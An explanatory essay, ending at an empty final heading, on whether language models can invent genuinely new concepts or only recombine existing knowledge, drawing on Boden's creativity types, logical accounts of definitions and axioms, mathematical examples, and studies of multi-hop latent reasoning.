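# Can language models create new concepts, or only connect existing ones?

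## The two claims and what is needed to follow them

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most researchers now agree that these models are unusually good at connecting existing knowledge because their training covers the literature of nearly every field. Many of the same researchers think the models cannot create fundamentally new concepts like those mathematicians introduced with group theory and Einstein introduced with general relativity.

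People held these two views before there was much evidence for either. In a short passage that Willison (2024) reposted, the software writer Jon Udell expected language models to boost the recombination of known ideas, but not to produce genuinely novel ones. Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, distinguished more sharply between new knowledge, which he argued is easy to produce, and new concepts, which are harder. He asked Anthropic's model Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington, and got a sourced answer (roughly half a billion) that probably nobody had believed before. But he struggled to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had ever implied that they exist.

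### How a language model works

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

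Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In training, developers run real text through the network and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A model's weights hold what it learned in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. During a task the model also has its context, which includes the question, any documents, and its own written reasoning. A chemist's brain changes when she thinks up a new concept, but a model that works one out during a task has it only in the context, and the next task starts from the same weights. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, compares such systems to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, and knows of no such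 person who produced a major novelty. The comparison is loose because somebody can save what the model wrote and put it into the next context.

Long thought depends on the context too. The network passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do before producing the next token. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, the researcher Cole Wyeth (2025) argued that this limit, together with training on one token at a time, made deliberation essentially impossible. Commenters on his post showed that he was partly wrong, because each position in the text can use intermediate results from earlier positions, so some thinking accumulates as the text grows. They also showed that no chain of calculation inside the network can be longer than the number of layers. Wyeth accepted both points. To think for longer, the model has to write its thoughts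 down and read them back.

Reinforcement learning comes after text prediction. The model attempts tasks and receives scores from a source such as a human rater, a software test or a proof checker. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A model that only predicts text is rewarded for writing what people would have written, but under reinforcement learning, a solution that no person ever wrote can score as well as a familiar one. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that a model choosing its next step stays within a field's existing understanding, but they allow an exception where later training has pushed it away from what it learned from human text. This exception is large because much of current training is reinforcement learning.

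An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. On each pass, the program gives the model the task, the latest result and a summary of earlier steps. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a search or code, and the program runs the command and adds the result to the context. Agents can also hand work to other agents. Axios' *AI is changing math* describes Claude coordinating about 60 subagents for a day and a half, using 31 million output tokens, to improve a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. A team like this partly makes up for the amnesia, because its shared notes grow even though no agent's weights change. It can also try many approaches that turn out to fail.

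### Why breadth matters

Mastering a field takes years, so some people master two and hardly anyone masters more. Somebody has to know both fields to see that a tool from one solves a problem in the other, and for many pairs of fields there may be no such person. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs, and a scholar who knows two fields covers one of them. A language model is trained on the literature of every field, though its grasp is uneven.

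Most of this debate borrows its account of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she writes that a computer could always throw ideas together, but that this is like shaking marbles in a bag. A combination has value only if some intelligible link joins its parts, and it takes a rich store of knowledge to find that link or even to appreciate it. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she therefore judged that combining ideas was the kind of creativity hardest for AI to model, since no system then had a stock of concepts close to what an ordinary adult builds up over a lifetime. Language models have reversed that ranking, and combining ideas is now the ability that sceptics concede to them.

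### Boden's three kinds of creativity

*Combinational creativity* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is one of Boden's examples.

*Exploratory creativity* is the search of what Boden calls a conceptual space, the set of things people can make or say under a field's current concepts and rules. Writing a new limerick is an example. Boden compares it to leaving the motorway and finding a village that was already on the map.

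*Transformational creativity* changes the rules of the space, which allows ideas that nobody could have had before. For example, the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms excludes rings. The chemist August Kekulé broke that rule by proposing that benzene is a ring, and his proposal opened up aromatic chemistry.

The claim that models are good at connecting knowledge is about combination. Most critics would now extend it to exploration, since a proof that settles an open question in a field's existing terms explores the field's conceptual space without changing it. The claim that models cannot create new concepts is about transformation. Franceschelli and Musolesi draw the same line, arguing that agents can combine and explore but not transform. They also give examples of what would count against their view, such as an agent that invented a new programming paradigm or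 a novel non-Euclidean geometry.

Boden acknowledges that there is no clear line between exploring a space and transforming it, because any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before. Someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental, and competent people may disagree.

She also points out that computers can easily change the rules. Long before language models, evolutionary programs altered their own rules at random and produced startling images, while a person picked the best of each generation to breed from. The hard part was telling the program which changes were good. So the claim that machines cannot change the rules of a conceptual space has been false for decades. To be defensible, the claim must be that language models do not find changes worth keeping.

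Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the mind that has them from ideas that are new to history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has been creative in the first sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

### Not yet, badly, or never

"Models cannot create new concepts" can mean that no model has done so yet, that present models are bad at it, or that no model with the same architecture ever will. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, though different evidence would refute each one.

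The "not yet" claim is that no language model has created a new concept so far. One well-documented case would refute it. A model would have to introduce a concept that appears in no earlier text, and people in the field would have to go on to use it. Such a case is hard to document because the researcher may have supplied the idea in the question, or an obscure paper in the training text may have contained it.

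The claim that models create concepts badly is about a rate, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require counting how often models produce concepts that prove useful, for a given amount of effort, and comparing that rate with capable researchers'. The human rate is very low. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf estimates that there are perhaps one or two scientific paradigm shifts a year across all of science. If models produced none for a few years, that would be weak evidence that they are worse at producing them than a typical scientist, since most scientists never produce one either.

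"Never" is the strongest reading. A single case would refute it too, but no number of failures could establish it, so it needs an argument from how models work. Rediscoveries also count against "never", though not against "not yet". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that should not be in its training data, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. The same test could use an old discovery and a model trained only on text from before it. *Pitfalls of Probability* mentions one such model, Talkie, whose training data stop at 1930. If a model like that arrived at a later concept by itself, "never" would be false, but "not yet" could still be true because people already had the concept. A few stray modern pages in the training data could give the answer away, and a failure would prove little if the model was simply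 weak.

A defender of "never" can also use the words "with this architecture" to narrow the claim after a counterexample appears. Gwern proposes a background loop that draws two stored facts at random, has a language model look for a link between them, has a critic model score the result, and saves the good ones as material for further combinations. Every part of this loop uses existing technology. If such a system invented a concept, the defender might reply that the loop had invented it, not the model. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore say in advance which additions to the model are allowed.

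### How critics put the question in early 2025

In early 2025 sceptics doubted even the claim that they now grant, that language models can connect existing concepts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked why models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok had answered in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but he was less sure when he returned to the question in February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025).

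Wyeth said more bluntly that models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Because they knew so much more than any person, he took this failure as a sign that they lacked some cognitive function. Abram Demski turned this claim into a question for readers of the forum LessWrong, "Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?" He thought the answer could plausibly be yes, because a model may piece together scattered text into a picture of the world that contains things no document states.

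The examples given in reply were weak. Demski himself had a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on a synthesis. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change of setup, which worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. Another reader cited FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs as part of an evolutionary search. A few of those programs built a cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions. An objector replied that the model had only generated programs within a larger system. A third example was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, to which models had contributed a conjecture and a proof. The proof was more elegant than the mathematicians' own, but they had already proved the result themselves and had picked the model-written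 proof out of many wrong ones.

When a reader asked what would count, Wyeth answered "conceptual knowledge production". But he also said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose, and that a true and reasonably novel paper led by an AI, in mathematics or physics, "would completely change my mind". He was treating two standards as one, since a model can settle a conjecture without introducing any concept. In early 2025 models had done neither, so nobody had much reason to distinguish them.

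Wolf kept the two claims apart in March. He wrote that models were filling in the gaps between things people already knew, and that he expected one to soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work. He said he would not call that a paradigm shift, by which he meant something closer to inventing the board game Go than to finding a brilliant move that solves a problem within its existing rules.

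A June 2025 commentary from the policy institute RAND, *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, makes a similar distinction. It treats successes such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as solutions to very hard but well-understood computational problems. A new conceptual idea, by contrast, makes a person say "I get it now" and build further on it. The commentary gives no example from a language model comparable to Kekulé's ring. It considers pure mathematics the most likely place for a first success, because a computer can check the proof. It also predicts years of ambiguity, because experts disagree about which results are new and important and will struggle to divide the credit.

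The guess about mathematics was right. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. For 2026, Pagel counts 13, all solved with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis. Wyeth's condition about proofs has been met many times, and the dispute has moved from results to concepts. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University, lists the human contributions that still deserve credit after excluding everything AI tools can reproduce. The list includes "creating concepts" but not proving theorems.

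## What makes a concept new

A new concept is harder to recognize than a new proof. As Gangloff (2026) concedes in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, every definition rests at some level on existing terms, so a critic can dismiss any new definition as only a combination of old ones. This dependence is easy to see in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean defines powers using multiplication, and multiplication using addition. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) measures such chains in Lean's main library and finds that, among ordinary definitions, the median chain is 7 layers deep and the longest is 60. The ten deepest all belong to measure theory, the general theory of length, area and probability. Measure theory introduced new concepts to mathematics, so a concept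 can be new even if it is built entirely from existing ones.

### What a definition adds

Logicians have an exact account of what a definition can do. Take a language L, add a term X together with its definition, and call the enlarged language L⁺. On the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out, a proper definition meets two conditions:

- *Eliminability*: for every formula of L⁺ there is a formula of L that is provably equivalent to it in L⁺. Anyone can therefore rewrite a statement about X without using X.
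- *Conservativeness*: any formula of L that is provable in L⁺ is already provable in L. The definition doesn't let anyone prove new things about the old subject.

A language that grows in this way is a definitional extension of the old one. The word "or" is a simple example. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh takes it from a 1937 article by Edward Huntington, which he quotes at length (Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*). Huntington's logic starts with only "and", written ab, and "not", written a′. He then defines a ∨ b ("a or b") as (a′b′)′, which means that a and b are not both false. One of his theorems is a(b ∨ c) = ab ∨ ac. Without the new symbol it becomes

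a(b′c′)′ = ((ab)′(ac)′)′

This is harder to read but equivalent. The same substitution works on every line of a proof, so any proof that uses "or" can be rewritten without it.

Huntington then asked why anyone had picked (a′b′)′ out of all the possible expressions and named it. He thought mathematics itself could not explain the choice. The postulates determine what a(b ∨ c) equals, but they don't make anyone ask that question, and he attributed both the question and the definition to human volition.

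A defined term can be more than shorthand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose Gx means that x is greater than 3 and less than 10. The old language could already state this condition for any x, but it may have had no single predicate for the property. The definition then adds a concept without adding any new claim about numbers. Whitehead and Russell took the opposite view, calling the definitions in their *Principia Mathematica* "typographical conveniences".

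### How a name changes what is within reach

Part of the answer to Huntington's question is that some expressions recur far more often than others. Suppose a 40-symbol expression occurs 1,000 times in a body of proofs. Written out each time, it takes up 40,000 symbols. Defining a one-symbol name for it takes 42 symbols (the name, an equals sign and the expression), and using the name 1,000 times takes another 1,000. The total is 1,042 symbols, about 97 percent fewer. If the expression occurred only once, naming it would lengthen the text from 40 symbols to 43.

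The savings multiply when definitions use earlier definitions. If a second definition uses the first name 40 times, the second name stands for 1,600 of the original symbols. Ten such layers take 420 symbols to write, and the tenth name stands for 40¹⁰ original symbols, or about ten thousand trillion.

Names also shorten the search for a proof. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. considers a ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step, which makes 100¹⁰ possible paths, far too many to try. If someone names a construction that replaces five steps, and the proof uses it twice, the proof becomes two steps long with 101 choices at each step, which makes 101² = 10,201 paths. Conservativeness guarantees that a proof without the name already existed, but nobody could have found it by search. Each name adds a choice at every step, however, so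 a mathematician who named every expression would have so many options that the names would stop helping.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, calculated how much a set of names can shorten expressions in simple models. Tally marks need 999,999 strokes for the number 999,999. With names for ten, a hundred and so on up to 100,000, the same number takes 54 symbols, nine of each size. A few names save this much because larger numbers have the same structure as smaller ones. But when order matters and the symbols obey no relations, some strings shrink by no more than a constant factor, even with many names. So a name is useful only where the subject has a pattern that the name can abbreviate. A mathematician who finds a useful definition has therefore learned something about the subject, even though the definition proves nothing.

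The same team then measured about 460,000 entries in Lean's library. When they replaced every name with what it stood for, the longest entry grew to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. As written, entries had a median length of roughly 50 to 120 tokens at most depths, while each extra layer about doubled the expanded length. But the library names lemmas and theorems as well as concepts, and the team found little compression when they counted only definition-like entries as names. The benefit also seems to vary by field. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a self-contained stock of reusable lemmas is harder to build in analysis than in algebra.

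Two vocabularies can be equivalent and still lead people to different discoveries. Numerical analysts write a square matrix as a product QR of two simpler matrices. If they multiply the factors in the opposite order, factor the result and repeat, the matrix usually settles into a form from which they can read off its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how it stretches space. Pure mathematicians know an equivalent fact about choosing perpendicular axes, but they did not discover this algorithm. Venkatesh thinks their language makes the algorithm harder to think of, because swapping the factors means little when the theorem is about axes.

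### What new axioms add

A new axiom, unlike a definition, can let people prove statements in the old vocabulary that were unprovable before. Some axioms look like definitions. Hume's Principle, for example, reads like a definition of "the number of". It states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs pair off one to one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who adds it to second-order logic can derive arithmetic and prove for every n that at least n objects exist, so the principle is not conservative.

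Stronger axioms can also shorten proofs of things that were already provable. Kurt Gödel announced the classic result in 1936, in work that *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes as the first study of proof length. First-order arithmetic makes general statements about whole numbers, second-order arithmetic also makes them about sets of numbers, and each higher order adds another level of sets. Gödel claimed that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems of one order have a proof of k steps in the next order up, while their shortest proof in their own order takes more than f(k) steps. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this claim. It also showed that the gap can be unbounded, meaning that one fixed number of steps is enough to prove each theorem in some infinite family in the stronger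 system, but no fixed number is enough for the whole family in the weaker one.

Gödel's result applies only to some theorems and compares systems with different axioms, so it is not evidence of what definitions can do. A computer can expand definitions mechanically, so there is always a computable limit on how much longer a proof becomes without them. That limit can still be enormous, as in the example with ten layers of names.

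### Four grades of novelty

These distinctions suggest four grades of novelty:

- A *new combination* puts known concepts together in a way nobody had tried, and needs no new term.
- A *new defined term* names an expression in old terms, and anyone could put the expression back wherever the name occurs.
- A *new kind of object* is a type of thing that a field did not previously study, and people can restate the field's old questions in terms of it.
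- *New rules* are changed axioms or basic assumptions, which the old framework does not imply.

A concept can have more than one of these grades, because a new kind of object may also have a definition in old terms.

Entropy is a good example of a combination that produced a new term. In the 1950s mathematicians had no general way to tell whether two Bernoulli shifts were really the same system. (A Bernoulli shift is a model of an endless series of independent random trials, such as coin tosses.) Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from statistical physics and redefined it for abstract systems. For a shift whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

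−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A fair coin has entropy 1 and a fair three-way draw about 1.585, so their shifts are different systems. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that shifts with equal entropy are the same system. For example, four outcomes of probability 1/4 give entropy 2, and one outcome of probability 1/2 with four of 1/8 also gives 2, so their shifts are equivalent. Entropy is a number attached to systems that people already studied, so it is not a new kind of object. It was still very fruitful. Gangloff points out that Lewis Bowen was extending it to further classes of systems in 2010.

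"Group" is a defined term, but groups were also a new kind of object. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its members, such as doing one rearrangement after another, and that meets a few conditions, for instance that every member has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call these conditions the group axioms, but they are only parts of a definition and assume nothing new about mathematics, so anyone can replace "is a group" with the full definition. Groups became a new kind of object through their use. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree, but this didn't explain why such formulas exist for some of these equations. Évariste Galois associated each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions, and showed that the equation can be solved using arithmetic and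 roots exactly when its group has a certain structure. Mathematicians could then study the group instead of looking for formulas.

The exact wording of the definition matters surprisingly little. Venkatesh lists versions from the early 1900s with three, four and five axioms, and a later one, which William McCune proved with software, that needs a single equation:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

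It picks out exactly the same objects, but Venkatesh says he could never use it in a course. A concept can also come before its definition. He and his coauthors worked out much of the theory of "hyperspherical varieties" from examples and expected properties before they had the five axioms they now use to introduce the term.

Whether negative numbers count as a new kind of object or as a term defined from existing ones depends on when one asks. In the arithmetic of counting numbers, x + 3 = 1 has no solution. Negative numbers provide one, but they break the rule that nothing comes before zero. For people who knew only counting numbers, they were a new kind of object and needed new rules. Much later, mathematicians defined them using pairs of counting numbers. The pair (1, 3) stands for 1 − 3, and (a, b) and (c, d) are the same number whenever a + d = b + c. Every statement about negative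 numbers then translates into one about pairs of counting numbers. With hindsight, negative numbers are a defined term, though people had used them for centuries without this definition.

Non-Euclidean geometry is the clearest case of new rules. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point outside it. For centuries people tried and failed to prove this from his other axioms. Nineteenth-century mathematicians instead assumed that there is more than one parallel, and in the resulting geometry the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. This contradicts Euclid's system, so adding definitions to that system could not have produced it. But the new geometry can still be translated into Euclid's terms. If the points are those inside a disc, and "line" means a diameter or a circular arc that meets the edge at right angles, the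 new axioms are true. This does not contradict Euclid because "line" has changed its meaning.

A concept's grade therefore depends partly on the language one starts from. This weakens the objection that a language model has only defined a new term, since Galois did that too. It would be better to object that nobody needed the term.

### What makes a concept important

In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney represent a field as a graph whose nodes are its assumptions and rules, with an arrow from each rule to whatever it depends on. The field's foundations are its axioms, the nodes that depend on nothing. A node's "transformative potential", their measure of its importance, is the number of other nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In ancient astronomy, for example, predictions of the planets' positions depended on Ptolemy's model of circles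 moving on circles, which depended on two axioms, that the Earth stands still at the center and that heavenly motion is circular and uniform. Each axiom scores 2, for the model and the predictions, and the model scores 1, for the predictions.

Schapiro and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring node is always an axiom, provided the field has any rules. If a rule R depends on u, then everything that depends on R also depends on u, and so does R itself. So u scores at least one more than R, and no rule can have the highest score. This follows almost directly from how they define the score, which measures how much a change could disturb, not whether the change is good. For example, putting the Moon at the center would score as high as putting the Sun there. They also limit the proof to changes in existing nodes and leave added nodes for later work, so the score doesn't cover mathematical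 groups or entropy, which people added without changing any axiom.

The graph is meant to capture Thomas Kuhn's 1962 account of scientific revolutions. During what Kuhn called normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a paradigm, a set of shared achievements and assumptions. When anomalies accumulate, they go back to first principles, and eventually a new paradigm may replace the old one. Schapiro and colleagues match puzzle-solving with Boden's combination and exploration, and revolution with transformation. But Kuhn was describing communities, so one person changing an axiom is not yet a revolution. A community can also replace its concepts without changing its axioms. Algebraic geometers rewrote their field several times in the twentieth century, and Venkatesh quotes David Mumford's recollection that Oscar Zariski and Jean-Pierre Serre "were really in fact doing the same thing"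 in totally different languages.

Rules can also be easy to change when little depends on them. In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) had a language model alter the assumptions of a task while keeping its fixed requirements, which they called transformational reasoning. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this was their strongest method for designing an electricity tariff and traffic control for a one-lane bridge. That is useful, but it changes the assumptions of one task, not those of a field.

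Asvin G. judges a concept by its effect on the search for solutions. An *implicit* concept changes which moves a solver tries first, and an *explicit* concept adds a move. His main example is whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements tells you almost nothing, because each failure rules out only one. But if the squares are colored in the alternating chessboard pattern, every domino covers one square of each color. The missing corners have the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so no arrangement works.

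Leonhard Euler did something similar when he asked whether a walk could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. He counted the bridges at each piece of land instead of trying routes. Such a walk is possible only if at most two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges, and Königsberg had four. Asvin G. argues that this calculation did not exist in the language of routes. A logician would call that too strong, since "the number of bridges at a piece of land" is an ordinary defined term, and a list of every possible route would also settle the question. But Euler's count takes seconds and works for any city, while the list would take far longer and cover only one.

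On this account, a good concept packs more information into each step, helps with a whole family of problems, breaks hard problems into checkable parts, opens new questions and connects different fields. Asvin G. puts more weight on new questions than on compression. For example, Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed from tables that prime numbers thin out at a predictable rate. The Riemann zeta function summarized that pattern and also let mathematicians ask where the function equals zero. That question would be very awkward to state about primes directly, and it turned out to reveal a lot about them.

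He suggests several ways a machine might create explicit concepts. It could find a structure that recurs across proofs and name it, or turn patterns inside a neural network into written definitions. Most ambitiously, it could design new systems of axioms and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible. He calls these research programs, not working algorithms, and says that a language model's concepts stay fixed during a single episode of reasoning. The weights do stay fixed, but a model can write a definition into its context and use it for the rest of the task.

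Gangloff proposes a test based on what happens after a concept is introduced. A new concept is typically short and "opens results not provable before it existed", whereas a counterexample is typically long and specific to one problem, like a list of 512 points that form a cap set. Read literally, the quoted condition conflicts with conservativeness, and group theory would fail it. The condition makes sense if "not provable" means that nobody could have found the proof in practice. The test is also slow, because a concept's consequences may take years to appear. Gangloff predicts from it that if AI systems produce concepts that mathematicians later accept as new, those concepts should be short and reused.

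Parts of this are measurable. Aksenov and colleagues propose comparing an entry's written length with its fully expanded length. This comparison can mislead on its own. For example, one abbreviation in Lean's library is 7 tokens long but expands to 10⁴⁸ terms simply because it refers to deep material. They therefore also propose a ranking like Google's PageRank, which would favor entries that other valuable entries use. They have not yet checked systematically whether such measures agree with mathematicians' sense of what is interesting.

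It may also matter who reuses a concept. When AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved a competition problem about two numbers a and b, it worked with remainders after division by ab + 1. Venkatesh would normally use remainders after division by a prime, partly because school algebra, including division, still works there. He sees no reason why primes should suit a machine as well as they suit him. A machine might therefore keep reusing a concept that people never adopt.

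### Can anyone learn a concept they cannot already express?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a concept they could not already express. He thought that learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. Suppose a teacher uses the made-up word "flurg" for anything green or square. To learn what the word means, a learner has to consider the hypothesis that things are flurg exactly when they are green or square. But a learner who can consider that hypothesis can already express the concept, and so learns only a word for it. Fodor concluded that basic concepts, which are not built from others, cannot be learned and must be innate.

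If this argument rules out new concepts in machines, it also rules them out in people. Galois, for example, would only have named something he could always have expressed. One response is to accept the argument but deny that it matters much. A person who could express a concept only at great length may never think of it until it has a short name.

The psychologist Susan Carey gave a more direct reply in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), denying that learners can only test hypotheses in terms they already have. Infants can keep track of three or four individual objects and roughly sense larger amounts, but neither ability can represent exactly seven. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that the next word in the list goes with one more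 object, and they apply this to the whole list. In this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, the words start as placeholders with an order but little meaning, and the child fills in the meaning later.

Fodor's defenders answer that a child who notices the pattern must already be able to think "one more". Carey's side can reply that the idea of adding one object to a small collection is not yet the idea of an endless number system. The two sides disagree about whether a child who goes from a few cases to all of them gains a new concept or only applies an old one.

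Placeholders resemble terms that mathematicians introduce through axioms without defining them. Beth's theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers such terms in first-order logic, where "all" and "some" range over individual things and not over sets of them. If the axioms fix exactly what a new term applies to in every interpretation of the old language, the term can be explicitly defined in the old language. Axioms can therefore go beyond the old language only if they leave the term's use partly open or rule out interpretations that the old language allowed. Pointing is another way to go beyond it. Someone who looks at a branch and says "let the insect on that branch be called Charlie" may introduce a name that no description in the old vocabulary could replace, because what the speaker sees determines which insect is meant.

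## How a model combines pieces of knowledge

A language model combines two facts much more reliably when both are in its context than when it has to recall them from its weights. This matters for discovery because nobody is likely to have written down the two facts behind an undiscovered connection in the same place.

### From a stored fact to an answer

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts: John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. A model's weights can hold both facts, but the facts have no effect until some text activates them. As the model processes the question, each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Some patterns in these numbers, called features,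 stand for particular things. The words "the performer of *Imagine*" produce a pattern for Lennon, although his name isn't in the question. Skills work similarly, so a request for a limerick activates what the model learned about rhyme.

If the model has to answer immediately, it must find the second fact in a layer above the one where the Lennon pattern formed. Earlier research suggests that models store each fact mostly in a few neighboring layers. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is in layer 10 and the Lennon pattern appears only in layer 20, the calculation has already passed the layer that stores the fact. Writing "John Lennon" first solves this problem because the name then enters at the bottom layer, and every layer is available for the second lookup.

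### Linking two facts silently

It is hard to test whether models can link facts without writing out the steps, because a model may remember the answer from text that mentions both facts together, as many web pages do with *Imagine* and Yoko Ono. To avoid this, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts, in which one fictional person is married to another, who was born in a fictional city. They trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the separate facts. They also trained the models on the combined question, "In which city was this person's spouse born?", for 450 of the chains, and tested them on the other 243. The models did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly, even though they recalled each separate fact perfectly.

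The researchers forced one model, Llama 3 8B, to store the first fact of each chain in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, but it still failed, so the order of storage was not the whole problem. They suspect the model also has trouble because a spouse's name is an output when it learns who someone's spouse is, but an input when it learns where the spouse was born. The internal pattern that produces the name may not work as the start of a new lookup.

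Llama 3 8B could link the invented facts without writing out its reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the same prompt. It also had some success when it already knew one of the facts from its original training. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator. On average, it answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues infer that models more easily combine knowledge that people have already recognized as related and put in one document, an advantage that undiscovered connections lack.

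Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a small eight-layer network they had trained on invented facts. It could link new pairs of facts if it had already used the second fact as the second step of another chain, but not if it had only learned that fact by itself. The lower layers identified the linking entity correctly, but for facts learned only by themselves, the upper layers had only learned to turn a finished answer into a word. The researchers then changed the network so that its output went through the same layers again, and it succeeded on all the kinds of pairs they tested.

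Large models have quickly become better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-fact questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. Gemini answered 34 percent of the three-fact questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-fact questions. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question as filler raised Gemini's two-fact score from 46 to 60 percent, perhaps because the extra tokens let the network do more computation.

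How often a model combines facts also depends on what links them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose answer might have appeared near the subject in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the link was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year.

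Subramani (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage roughly four or five steps by September 2026, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One of his 24 prompts starts from Einstein's birth city and goes through a river, a capital, an airport and an inventor's surname to a chemical element. Astra answered correctly 20 percent of the time and Sol never did. When the question started from the capital instead, Astra was always right and Sol was right 30 percent of the time.

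*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra uses looped layers in part of its network. The same kind of change helped Zhang and colleagues' small network. Subramani suspects that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, whereas OpenAI attributes the gain to the model being more intelligent in general. Subramani's test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

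Other current models still combine facts from the prompt more reliably than facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. All three combined two facts from the prompt 100 percent of the time, but two facts from memory only 37 to 64 percent of the time, although they knew every fact. With four or more facts from memory, they succeeded at most 12 percent of the time. Long chains were hard even with the facts in the prompt. Kimi's score fell from 99 percent with three facts to 29 percent with six.

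Smaller models struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on a trillion tokens, had to work out a person's birth year from a few sentences. The best scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. The ability seems to need larger models or more training.

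These limits matter less when a model can write out intermediate steps, because it can recall one fact, add it to the context and use it to find the next. But it still has to come up with the first fact.

### Inferring what no document states

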